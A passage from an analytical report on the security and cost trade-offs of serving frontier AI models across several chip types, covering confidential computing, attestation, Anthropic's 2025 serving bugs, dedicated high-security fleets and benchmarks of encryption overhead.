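The host processor can change even when the accelerator does not. Google's TPU 8t runs alongside Google's own Axion processor. The TPU 8tx uses the same accelerator silicon with AMD's Epyc processors, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. The links between accelerators must also be secured separately, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic left them out of their design.

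Using more kinds of chip also involves more people. A developer needs engineers who understand each kind well enough to find faults on live machines, and it will sometimes need help from the maker's staff. Makers also work with other companies. The Next Web reports that Broadcom designs the TPU 8t and MediaTek the TPU 8i for Google, and that Google was talking to Marvell about two more chips. Each additional chip designer is another company where an attacker could try to plant a backdoor.

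Running on four kinds of chip does not quadruple the security work, because much of a serving system does not depend on the type of chip. One key-management service, one central store and one staff log-in system can serve the whole fleet. Amazon uses its Nitro cards and hypervisor in both its Nvidia and Trainium servers. A developer that already rents Nvidia GPUs from Amazon therefore takes on a new compiler, driver and network when it adds Trainium, but not a new cloud provider. Adding TPUs is a bigger step for such a developer, because they are usually housed in Google's buildings and run by its staff.

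### Three faults in Claude in 2025

Anthropic has described what can go wrong when a company runs one model on several kinds of chip. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. The company traced the complaints to three overlapping faults, summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The faults made answers worse but did not leak weights.

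| Fault | Where it arose | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different length of text | Routing | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong setting caused errors as the model generated tokens | TPU servers for Anthropic's own API | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August; Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
| The compiler produced faulty code for choosing tokens | Google's XLA compiler for TPUs | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

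Before choosing a token, the serving software picks out the most probable ones, an operation called top-k. On TPUs, Anthropic used an approximate version, which is faster than an exact one. On 25 August it installed new code meant to improve how Claude chose tokens. The code itself was sound, but it triggered a compiler fault that nobody had noticed.

Anthropic withdrew the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after seeing that users' complaints about that model matched the fault. Its engineers could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too as a precaution. The company then worked with the XLA team on the compiler and replaced the approximate top-k with an exact one that calculates at higher precision. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the matter resolved on 17 September.

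The mixture of hardware made all three faults harder to find. "Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates," Anthropic wrote. Its standard tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy controls also limit when its engineers may read users' conversations (quoted in Willison, 2025), so the engineers could not look at many of the bad answers they were trying to explain.

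Anthropic holds its different versions of Claude to what it calls strict equivalence standards, so that a customer should get equally good answers from any chip. The 2025 faults show how much work this takes. A change that is harmless on one chip can break something on another, so the company has to test every change on every kind of chip, in each configuration it uses there. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered publicly whether the flexibility was worth slower development and a worse customer experience. His question is fair, though he works for a competitor that has its own chips.

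Keeping several stacks equally secure is probably harder than keeping their answers equally good, because users notice bad answers and complain, but nobody outside the company would notice a debugging function left on or a driver one update behind. One of the three faults was a wrong setting on one group of servers. A wrong security setting could arise in the same way and last much longer than a week.

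The case also shows a conflict between repair and secrecy. Controls that keep engineers away from conversations, or from the memory of a machine that holds weights, slow them down when something breaks. With four kinds of chip, people will ask for exceptions more often. Anthropic responded to the wrong TPU setting by adding tests for unexpected characters to its software release process, and a developer could check each chip's security settings at the same point.

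### What each chip does to keep the operator out

The four makers offer very different protection against the people who run the machines. The table sets out what they claimed in late 2026.

| Chip | Encryption | Attestation of the accelerator itself | Availability in public clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | On the way to the GPU; Blackwell can also encrypt links among up to eight GPUs | Yes, with a key built into each GPU | On sale |
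| AMD MI455X | Memory and links between GPUs | Yes | Chip launched in July 2026; no clear sign of a confidential service |
| Google TPU 8tx | Host memory and data in transit | The host checks each TPU's identity and settings | "Coming soon" |
| Google Ironwood TPU | Protected hosts in Google's own private AI service | Only in that service, as far as is public | Chip on sale, without confidential computing |
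| Amazon Trainium2 | Promised in 2024; current status unclear | Amazon attests the server's software | Chip on sale |
| Amazon Trainium3 | As for Trainium2 | Not on Amazon's mid-2026 list for server attestation | Chip on sale |

Nvidia is furthest ahead in confidential computing that customers can rent. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* describes its confidential GPU service as generally available. *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) reports a version with the cheaper RTX PRO 6000, which was still in preview in July. The Apple service that runs on Google's machines also relies on a combination of Intel and Nvidia hardware, so at least one very demanding customer has examined that combination closely.

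AMD makes equally broad claims for its newest chip, listing device attestation, encrypted memory and encryption on every link between GPUs. If the memory encryption covers the accelerator's own memory, it would encrypt weights that Nvidia's design leaves unencrypted there and protects with hardware barriers instead. But Helios only went into production in July 2026, according to ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026), and these features help a developer only once a cloud company turns them on and lets customers check them. Older AMD GPUs in a fleet would not gain them.

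Google has protected TPUs for its own purposes for at least a year. Its Private AI Compute service, launched in November 2025, runs on TPU servers from which Google removed the shell, the command line administrators use to change a machine's software (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reports that only attested programs may run on these servers, and that Google says it has secured them against physical data theft.

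Customers who rented TPUs had no equivalent. Google announced the TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026, and in Gibson (2026), *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, Google's Mark Lohmeyer calls it the first to bring hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs. The AMD processor in each server checks the TPUs' identity and security settings, then extends its own protected memory to them. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists the system as "coming soon", and TechRadar found Google documentation stating that customers could not yet attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. Anthropic, which has served Claude on TPUs since at least 2025, did not have this product, though it may have a private arrangement.

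The TPU 8tx could matter most outside Google's buildings. Selected customers will be able to install it in their data centres, and Oracle has said it will offer TPUs on its cloud. If the system were in Oracle's data centre, the company running the machine would no longer be the one that designed the chip. Nvidia's GPUs are usually run this way already.

#### Amazon's different approach

Amazon relies mainly on the server around the accelerator for security. AWS says that Nitro's ban on operator access also covers data a customer sends to an accelerator. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, makes the same claim for all of Amazon's hardware platforms and AI chips. Also in 2026, Amazon launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that virtual machines on one server cannot read each other's data. The proof is strong evidence of protection against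 other customers on the same server, but it provides little evidence about what an accelerator does with the weights it receives.

Customers can check part of Amazon's claim. In September 2025, AWS began offering attestation for its virtual machines, including those with AI chips (AWS 2025). AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists what the attestation report covers, such as the program that starts the operating system and the options passed to it. No entry is reserved for the accelerator. Amazon controls the earliest start-up code and keeps the values in its entries constant so that it can update the code safely. Customers therefore cannot tell from those entries which version ran. Amazon's hypervisor signs the report, whereas an Nvidia GPU signs a report about itself.

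Support also varies between chip generations. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists Trainium2 servers and several types with Nvidia GPUs, but not Trainium3. A developer that moved its model from Trainium2 to Trainium3, Amazon's newest chip, for a lower price could therefore lose a check it had before.

In April 2024 Amazon announced that weights and other secrets would stay encrypted all the way into Trainium2, and that it would offer the same for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, as AWSInsider (2024) reported. AWS's current description of memory encryption covers the servers' main processors and does not mention accelerators. Amazon may have built the encrypted route without advertising it, but customers cannot confirm this from what it has published.

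### How the weakest chip sets the protection of a fleet

A thief can choose which kind of chip to attack. Copies prepared for different chips contain the same weights, apart from rounding. Someone who stole the Trainium version would have to rearrange the weights to run them on Nvidia GPUs, which would take skilled engineers some time but wouldn't require any other secret information.

Suppose, for illustration only, that each kind of chip with good hardware protection carries a 0.2 percent risk of theft a year, that each kind without it carries a 2 percent risk, and that these risks are independent.

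| Kinds of chip with good protection | Risk if the thief attacks only the weakest | Risk if the thief attacks all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 7.8% |
| Three | 2% | 2.6% |
| All four | 0.2% | 0.8% |

A thief who gets only one attempt will target the unprotected kind of chip, so protecting three of the four kinds achieves nothing against them. If the thief can try all four, protecting three helps a good deal, but most of the remaining risk comes from the fourth. The share of the fleet on that chip hardly matters, because breaking into one such server is enough to steal the weights. A developer that advertises attestation on 90 percent of its machines may therefore be little safer than one that has it on half.

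If one encryption key opens every stored copy of the weights, releasing it to a weakly protected chip puts the copies at all the other sites at risk. Using a separate key for each kind of chip would prevent this, though a thief who broke the weak chip's protection would still have one complete copy of the model.

A developer could also reserve its most valuable model for the hardware with the best protection and run older or smaller models elsewhere. This would reduce flexibility, because machines barred from holding that model could not be used to serve it when demand jumps. The loss would be large for Anthropic, which relies on moving work to wherever there is room.

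### The case for variety

Wilson's slides list "diversity" among the principles for designing secure systems, alongside "reduced complexity" and "minimal trusted elements". These principles are hard to satisfy together. Using several kinds of chip would prevent a single flaw from bringing down the whole fleet, but using only one would reduce complexity and let engineers learn it thoroughly.

The 2025 faults offer some support for using several kinds of chip. According to Anthropic, the compiler error did not affect customers who used Claude through third-party platforms such as Amazon's. A fleet of only TPUs would have had the error everywhere the new code was installed.

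The benefit is much greater for keeping a service running than for keeping weights secret. Suppose each kind of chip has a 1 percent chance in a year of developing a serious flaw, independently of the others. The service stops completely only if all four fail together, which has a probability of

0.01⁴ = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. But the weights are at risk if even one of the four has a flaw that a thief can use, and the probability of that is

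1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9 percent.

With a single kind of chip, the chance of a total service failure and the chance of a usable flaw would both be 1 percent. Adding the other three kinds makes a total failure almost impossible but a usable flaw almost four times as likely.

Real flaws are less independent than this, which weakens both effects. AMD's memory protection technology is part of the TPU 8tx and Google's Private AI Compute, and many servers with Nvidia GPUs also use AMD processors. A serious flaw in that technology could expose several supposedly separate kinds of machine at once. Similarly, everything Anthropic rents from Amazon shares Nitro.

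Using different kinds of chip can also help the checks described earlier, in which a trusted machine recomputes a sample of the outgoing answers. If an attacker had corrupted the compiler for one kind of chip, a second machine of the same kind might reproduce the corruption and miss it, but a different kind of chip would expose it. However, different chips round numbers differently, so the check would have to tolerate more innocent differences, and a thief could hide more data among them.

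The strongest security argument for using several kinds of chip is that a developer can stop using one and still serve its model. When researchers publish a serious flaw in a chip, a company that uses only that kind has to stop serving its model or keep running it on machines it knows are vulnerable. A company with four kinds can stop releasing keys to the affected chips, erase the weights from them and send the traffic to the others, which shortens the time a thief has to exploit the flaw.

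Whether the company really can do this depends on how much spare capacity it has. If the four kinds of chip each provide a quarter of a fleet, losing one leaves 75 percent. A fleet that was 70 percent busy could absorb the loss. One that was 90 percent busy would have to turn away

(90 − 75) ÷ 90 ≈ 17 percent

of its requests until the repair was finished. Companies buy several kinds of chip largely because they are short of capacity, so many of them would be close to the second case, and would be tempted to leave the vulnerable machines running.

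## What dedicated serving fleets cost in idle machines and construction

A dedicated fleet is a set of machines reserved for one developer's models. It cannot use other customers' capacity when demand jumps, and its spare machines sit idle when demand falls. The owner therefore bears the cost of lower utilisation, the share of a fleet's capacity that does useful work over a period. If the fleet must also be housed in a guarded building, the owner pays for the building too.

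### Why separate pools need more spare machines

Suppose a service keeps 1,000 replicas busy on average. Because requests arrive at random, the number needed at any moment typically differs from the average by about the square root of the average, which is 32 replicas, or 3 percent. For a service that averages 100 busy replicas, the typical difference is 10 replicas, or 10 percent. The percentage is smaller for the larger service because a rush from some customers often coincides with a lull among others.

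Engineers use this fact to decide how many machines to buy:

replicas needed = R + β√R

R is the average number of busy replicas, and β is a constant that depends on the level of service the operator wants, as *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) explains. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) traces the rule back to Agner Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt formalized it in 1981. By their formula, about 22 percent of requests wait when β is 1, and fewer than 3 percent when β is 2.

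With β at 2, a single pool needs

1,000 + 2 × √1,000 ≈ 1,063 replicas,

while ten separate pools that share the same work need

10 × (100 + 2 × √100) = 1,200.

| Number of equal pools | Replicas needed | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,063 | 94% |
| 4 | 1,126 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,200 | 83% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 71% |

Splitting one pool into ten raises the machine cost of each request by 13 percent, but the increase is smaller for larger services. With 10,000 busy replicas, one pool would run at 98 percent utilization and ten pools at 94 percent.

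Even that may overstate the saving from pooling at a large developer. *FleetOpt* (2026) simulated fleets that received 1,000 requests a second and found that waiting was negligible and that fleet size depended entirely on the utilisation cap, the highest average load the operator allows. With a cap of 85 percent, chosen to leave room for breakdowns and bad forecasts, one pool for the 1,000 busy replicas would need 1,176, only 2 percent fewer than the ten pools. A frontier developer could therefore split its fleet among a few large sites with little extra queueing.

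The rule also assumes that customers act independently. If a news event sends everyone to the model at once, all the pools overflow at the same time and sharing does not help. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) examines how to adapt the rule for demand that is more volatile than expected.

Having very few sites also means keeping a larger share of machines spare. If the service has to survive the loss of any one site, two sites must each be able to carry the whole load, so half the machines are spare. With three sites a third are spare, and with ten sites a tenth. A developer that keeps its weights at two isolated sites for secrecy may have to buy twice as many machines as its load requires, or accept that a fire or power cut could halve its capacity.

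### The limit set by the daily cycle

The average utilisation of a fleet sized for the busiest hour and restricted to serving cannot exceed average demand divided by peak demand. If peak demand is twice the average, the limit is 50 percent.

*ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Microsoft trace in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times as many requests as the day's average minute. A fleet sized for that peak can average at most 59 percent utilisation.

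The daily cycle in demand usually affects utilization more than the number of pools does. If the service above averages 1,000 busy replicas but needs 2,000 at its peak, one pool requires 2,089 replicas and runs at 48 percent utilization, while ten pools require 2,283 and run at 44 percent. A service with customers on several continents has a flatter cycle, because Asia's working day falls during the American night. An isolated site that serves only one country's government agencies lacks this advantage.

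DeepSeek has published enough figures to show what the cycle costs. Over 24 hours in February 2025, its service used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight GPUs, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the servers it used cost about $87,100 a day. Keeping all 278 for serving would have added

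(278 − 226.75) × 8 × 24 × $2 ≈ $19,700 a day,

or 23 percent. DeepSeek avoided this by moving some servers to research and training at night, as The Decoder reports. It could do so only because the same machines were allowed to do both kinds of work.

### How busy real fleets are

The published figures on utilisation measure several different things.

| Fleet | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, February 2025 | Average servers in use as a share of the peak | 82% |
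| About 8,050 GPUs in production clusters studied by Tencent and Peking University | Share of time in which background jobs could run on them | 34.6% |
| A major cloud company's inference cluster | GPU memory in use | Mean 43%, median 29% |
| ByteDance's production cluster | GPU memory in use | 42% |
| Eight H800 GPUs replaying a day of real traffic | GPU computing units busy | 18.9% |

The second row comes from *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The two memory figures come from *Harvest* (2026), which collects other teams' measurements. The last row comes from Gao and colleagues. The replay is weak evidence about real fleets because the researchers chose how many GPUs to give a small model with 8 billion parameters.

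A machine can show low GPU utilization and still have no room for more work. While a model generates tokens, its GPUs spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so their computing units can be mostly idle even when the machine is fully occupied. Conversely, *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) warns that a GPU can look busy for reasons that have little to do with useful work.

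Cost per token depends almost directly on utilisation, because most of the cost is the same whether or not a machine is answering requests. Uptime Institute's *Where to deploy AI inference* (2026) names utilisation and the spreading of fixed costs as the main influences on cost per token. Switching off idle machines saves little, because New Street Research, an investment research firm, estimates that annual depreciation on chips and servers is about seven times the electricity bill.

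If DeepSeek's whole cost for the day is assigned to its 168 billion output tokens, each million cost 52 cents. With a fleet fixed at 278 servers, a million would have cost 64 cents, and with a fleet twice the size needed for the average load, $1.04.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published comparable figures. The most useful figure would be the number of tokens a fleet serves in a month, divided by the number it could serve at full load while meeting its response-time targets.

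### Filling the quiet hours

The best way to use GPUs that the daily cycle of demand leaves idle is to give them work that can wait. Valve, a system that Liu and colleagues built, runs such work on GPUs that are also serving customers. When a customer's request arrives, Valve pauses the background job within a millisecond. It restarts the job only after the GPU has had no customer work for twice the longest normal gap between tokens, so each answer interrupts the job at most once. If the request needs more memory, Valve takes it from the background job, which later recomputes what it lost.

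The operators have used Valve in production for more than three months. Background jobs filled an average of 34.6 percent of GPU time and did work that would otherwise have required 2,170 more GPUs. Customers waited less than 5 percent longer for the first token of an answer.

An isolated site could do the same by selling batch processing of such work, for which Anthropic charges half the normal price on Claude Mythos 5.1. If a fleet is 50 percent full at normal prices and batch work fills another 40 percent at half price, its income rises 40 percent, from 50 to 70 units. The site would not need a higher egress limit, because the outgoing line has spare capacity at night. It would be hard to find enough of this work among the few approved customers of a site like RAND's.

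Research could use more of the machines' idle time, but it brings in more people and software. RAND's design uses fixed software, which rules out most experiments, while the SL5 Task Force's enclaves allow research with tested and signed code.

Some experimental training methods would also put more secrets on the serving machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights according to the results. Gao and colleagues ran the attempts on spare serving GPUs, which made training 1.3 to 3.3 times faster than on a fixed set of machines. After each round, the training cluster must send the updated weights to the serving cluster. More than 95 percent of the weights stay the same in each round, so the system sends only the changes, which takes less than 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit-per-second link. A developer that used this method on its public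 fleet would put its next model on the same machines as its current one, months before release.

### Construction and delay

There appears to be no public estimate of how much more an SL5 serving site would cost than an ordinary one. Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars is for whole facilities. However, the parts of the cost can be roughly compared.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre. It values an American site of this size at about $10 billion over its twelve-year life. The paper cites a Bank of America figure that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost of current data centres, so thicker walls and better doors affect only the remaining 20 percent. If security made that 20 percent a quarter more expensive, the total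 capital cost would rise by 5 percent.

The closest guide to the total cost is Amazon's plan to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for the US government, some of it in cloud regions for secret and top-secret work. That is about $38 billion a gigawatt, or $3.8 billion for 100 megawatts. Amazon does not separate the cost of security from the cost of chips.

The table uses these figures to compare possible problems and extra costs at a 100-megawatt site. The 25 percent construction premium, the 5 percent revenue loss and the salaries are illustrative.

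| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Idle machines reduce revenue by 5% | $850 million over the site's life |
| Opening a year late | $550 million over the site's life |
| Building, power and cooling cost 25% more | $190 million at the start |
| Opening three months late | $178 million over the site's life |
| Parts for enclosures, jammers and sensors | Under $31 million at the start |
| Two vetted people on site at all times | $3 million a year |

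Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that 5 percent more revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value. The first row assumes that lost revenue reduces the value at the same rate. On these figures, a developer should worry more about idle machines and late opening than about construction costs.

The delay that security would add is unknown. An ordinary project in the United States takes about 24 months from approval to running chips. Extra shielding and inspections could lengthen this, but they might not if builders do the work while waiting for a grid connection, which is often the slowest step. IAPS notes that building security features in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later. Itemised quotations for the same building with and without the SL5 requirements, including opening dates, would settle most of the question.

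*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that parts for the enclosures, jammers and sensors would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computing cluster. Labour to install and inspect the equipment would be extra. The author spent three weeks on the study and was designing for a different purpose, letting inspectors check that a country was keeping a treaty on AI. The design tolerates hidden signals of a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, a 1 TB model would take about 50 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a twentieth of a second.

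### Staff, suppliers and software

The SL5 standard requires two people with the highest vetting grade to be present at all times. Covering one post day and night takes about five employees, so two posts take ten. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $3 million a year. That is about 0.1% of the annual revenue of a new 100-megawatt site, which earns nearly $2.4 billion, but about 12% of the revenue of a 1-megawatt site, which earns about $24 million. For the same total capacity, a few large sites therefore cost less to guard than many small ones.

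Other staff costs are harder to estimate. Guards may have to respond to alarms in the most sensitive areas within five minutes, so in practice they would need to be stationed nearby. Thiergart and colleagues also want people to review material that the screening software flags as suspicious, though reviewing a sample may be enough. If a public service received ten million requests a day and flagged one in a thousand, reading each flagged request for a minute would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Employees in the most trusted posts would have to accept close monitoring and some restrictions after they leave, and would probably expect higher pay, though no developer has said how much higher.

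Checking suppliers has no public price either. The standard calls for physical inspection and tests for counterfeit parts, and MIRI's study gives a formula for how many devices to examine. If a share p of them are faulty and inspectors examine n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Inspectors have to examine about 300 chips to be 95 percent sure of noticing that someone has altered 1 percent of a fleet. Even if they destroyed every chip they tested, a fleet of 100,000 would lose only 0.3 percent of its chips. But a spy may need to alter only one chip, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it. Buyers could ask manufacturers to do more of the checking, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that buyers have little leverage because so few companies make AI hardware.

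Running the same software for months costs money when the rest of the industry's software is improving. Suppose new serving software raises output per chip by 3 percent a month, and an isolated site installs it only every six months, after testing and formal proofs. The site would average about 8 percent less output than one that updated continuously. If the proofs took months, the gap would be wider. RAND's proposed prototype could show how long an update takes.

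Shutting down a new 100-megawatt site for a day to investigate a security alarm would also cost more than $6 million in revenue. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the value of lost computing time complicates the decision to shut down a training site, and operators of a busy serving site would face the same pressure to keep it running.

### What isolated cloud regions charge

Prices for government cloud regions are the closest thing to a market test of what dedicated fleets cost. Amazon's GovCloud serves US agencies and regulated companies, and it is separate from Amazon's ordinary cloud and requires its own account. The site CloudPrice compares prices for the same basket of machines across Amazon's regions.

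| Region | Average price compared with Amazon's cheapest region | Rank among 36 regions, cheapest first | Machine types on offer, out of 1,424 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovCloud (US-West) | 10.0% higher | 17th | 772 |
| GovCloud (US-East) | 17.8% higher | 27th | 561 |

CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-West)* and *GovCloud (US-East)* show that prices in both regions fall within Amazon's ordinary range. Nine regions cost more than even the eastern one. For a developer that wants the newest accelerators, GovCloud's limited choice may be a bigger drawback than price. Atonement Licensing's *AWS GovCloud* (2026) gives a higher premium of 15 to 30 percent, but Atonement is a consultancy that sells help negotiating cloud contracts.

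A government region can also pool demand among its own customers. Since June 2026, GovCloud customers have been able to reserve between one and 64 GPU servers for up to six months, including for surges in inference (AWS 2026). Pooling reduces idle time but brings back the problem of copies of model weights left on returned machines.

The 10 percent premium for keeping a request in one Bedrock region also applies to regional service on Google's Vertex AI, according to Anthropic, and to keeping requests in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. Without the US restriction, Anthropic may send requests to other regions "for speed and availability", according to its *Enable US-only inference*. The premium pays for limiting requests to a smaller pool of machines and does not include a more secure building.

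None of these prices measures the cost of SL5. GovCloud lacks the diodes, capped outgoing lines and fixed software that RAND and the SL5 Task Force propose. Amazon's secret and top-secret regions are closer, since they have no connection to the public internet, but they appear to have no public price list. Cloud companies also negotiate prices privately for regions built for a single customer. Comparing the price of an eight-GPU server across Amazon's ordinary, GovCloud and top-secret regions would give a first estimate of the premium, although part of any difference might be extra profit from customers who cannot go elsewhere.

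## What attestation costs and what it protects against

A developer that relies on attested hardware does not have to pay for shielded walls and vetted guards at every site, but its servers run slower because they have to encrypt the traffic between the processor and the GPUs. Published measurements of the loss range from about 1 percent to nearly 40 percent of a server's output.

### Four benchmarks

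Asad and Grunseid ran the most thorough tests, on a server with an Intel processor and eight B200 GPUs. They measured each model with the protection on and off and changed nothing else. Their main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, and ran 32 requests at a time, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. Protection reduced output by about 3 percent on eight chips and 1.5 percent on four. But it reduced output by 34 to 39 percent when they ran a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one chip with the standard version of the serving program SGLang.

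Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company that gains if developers believe the cost is low, but they published unfavourable results as well as favourable ones and described their set-ups in detail. Most of their figures come from single runs, and results varied by about 2 percentage points between runs, but they repeated the main test at least five times each way.

The other three teams each used one GPU and a smaller model. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, sent requests at a fixed rate to a rented Google Cloud server. Turning protection on cut Mistral-7B's output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 994 to 820. The first token of an answer took 22 percent longer to arrive with Mistral-7B and 28 percent longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

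*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that confidential computing reduced throughput by only 4 to 8 percent for Llama 2 7B on an H100 rented from Microsoft. The loss shrank with more simultaneous requests or longer inputs. Intel, which makes processors with these protections, supported the work. Schambach and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 with and without confidential computing and found a throughput gap of 63 percent with one request at a time and 35 percent with 64.

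A loss of L means that an operator needs

1 ÷ (1 − L) − 1

more machines for the same work, so a 3 percent loss requires about 3.1 percent more. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but they divide the lost output by the protected output, so these figures are already the extra machines needed. Measured against the unprotected output, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent. Schambach and colleagues seem to use the same convention. A true loss of 63 percent would have made each token take 2.7 times as long, and they measured at most 1.7 times.

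| Test | Loss of output | Extra machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s, tuned software | 3% | 3.1% |
| The same, with answers of only 256 tokens | 14.4% | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, standard software | 34–39% | 52–64% |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | 21.1% |
| Chrapek and colleagues, one H100 | 4–8% | 5–8% |
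| Schambach and colleagues, one H200 | 26–39% | 35–63% |

In the earlier example of 12,500 servers, a 3 percent loss would require about 390 more servers and a 39 percent loss about 8,000 more. Every added server holds a copy of the weights, so badly configured protection also creates more copies to protect.

### A charge per command and a charge per byte

Asad and Grunseid trace the loss to two separate charges. The GPU's own arithmetic runs at almost full speed.

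Protection increases the time the processor takes to send the GPU a command from 3.45 microseconds to 15.7, because the protected command channel is encrypted. A language model needs many commands for every token. In a test program that imitated a small model, the processor sent about 181 commands per step, and each step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. The processor can also record the whole sequence once and have the GPU replay it on a single command, a method called a CUDA graph. With a CUDA graph, the step took only 4 percent longer with protection on.

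Real serving programs usually record the sequence in pieces. The program vLLM sent about 185 commands per step for a 9-billion-parameter model, which should add

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

Protection added a measured 2.28 milliseconds to a step that took 4.51 milliseconds without it. The delay stays the same however many requests the GPU handles in a step, so its relative effect is largest when the model is small or there are few requests. This fits the results of Schambach and colleagues, who found that the gap between protected and unprotected performance nearly halved as they added requests.

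Protection also slows standard serving software by making the GPU wait while data is copied. SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. With protection on, these steps can't overlap, and GPU utilisation in the Qwen3-8B test fell from 74 to 57 percent. Asad and Grunseid used a patch that gives the copying to a separate worker so the GPU can carry on. With the patch, a 72-billion-parameter model on one chip lost a median of 1.2 percent of its performance across ten combinations of input and output length. Serving programs did not yet include this change as standard in June 2026, so an operator who only switched protection on would have had the larger performance loss.

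Encryption adds overhead to each byte that chips exchange. It slowed the links between B200s by 10 to 18 percent, and short messages took about four times as long to arrive. The effect on customers depends on how engineers divide the model among chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of each layer and must combine their results before continuing. These exchanges are large while the model processes a prompt and small while it generates an answer, so the percentage slowdown is smaller for long answers. With 1,024 tokens of input, the performance loss was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens, 7 percent for 1,024, and between 1 and 4 percent for 2,048.

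How the model is divided among chips matters even more with long prompts and short answers. When chips shared the attention calculation, in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, the loss grew from 9 percent for prompts of 4,000 tokens to 14.5 percent for 32,000. For a 397-billion-parameter model whose chips did not share that calculation, the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent. A programming tool that sends a long file and receives a one-line command could therefore have a small or large loss, depending on a division of the model that its users don't see.

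Running each copy of a model on fewer chips also reduces encrypted traffic. Four B200s running MiniMax-M2.7 produced 94 percent as many tokens as eight, so a server with two copies on four chips each could produce nearly twice as many tokens as a server with one copy on eight. Each server would hold twice as many copies, but the developer would need about half as many servers. This saving is not available for the largest models, since a 1 TB model would not fit on four B200s.

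The two overheads do not explain every difference. Wang and colleagues and Chrapek and colleagues both used a single H100, so traffic between chips added no overhead in either study, yet the losses differ by a factor of two to four. Differences in serving software, host processors and request patterns may all have contributed. Wang and colleagues did not measure which steps took the extra time.

### Costs that the benchmarks leave out

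The largest gap concerns models that run across several servers, as in the 96-chip DeepSeek deployment. A network card can normally move data directly between GPUs in different servers. Nvidia's protected mode blocks this on the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, so the data must pass through the processor and the slow encrypted path at each end. Chrapek and colleagues cite a measurement of 3 GB a second for protected H100s, compared with 40 GB without protection. Encrypting the network traffic itself can add up to 90 percent overhead.

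Services that separate prefill from decode would slow down most, because they send the KV cache from one group of machines to the other for every request. If the cache for a long document took up 6 GB, moving it would take 2 seconds at the protected speed and 0.15 seconds at the ordinary speed. A developer with such a service cannot assume a loss of only 3 percent. A new standard called TDISP would let the GPU and the network card join the protected virtual machine directly, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not support it.

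Attestation seems to be quick. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 trials for a protected virtual machine with one GPU. It would take somewhat longer in deployment, because their verifier ran on the same server and skipped some checks that it could not yet perform on the test hardware. The delay would still be negligible for a model replica that runs for hours.

Protection slows training more than serving, because chips exchange far more data during training. On the same eight B200s, protected training took 11 to 13 percent longer in the best configurations. An operator that moves its serving machines to training at night, as DeepSeek does, would therefore see a larger slowdown at night than during the day.

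Protected mode also turns off GPU timing and profiling tools, so engineers would take longer to find faults like the ones that degraded Claude in 2025.

None of the benchmarks shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed that it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, a feature that blocks unapproved software when a machine starts.

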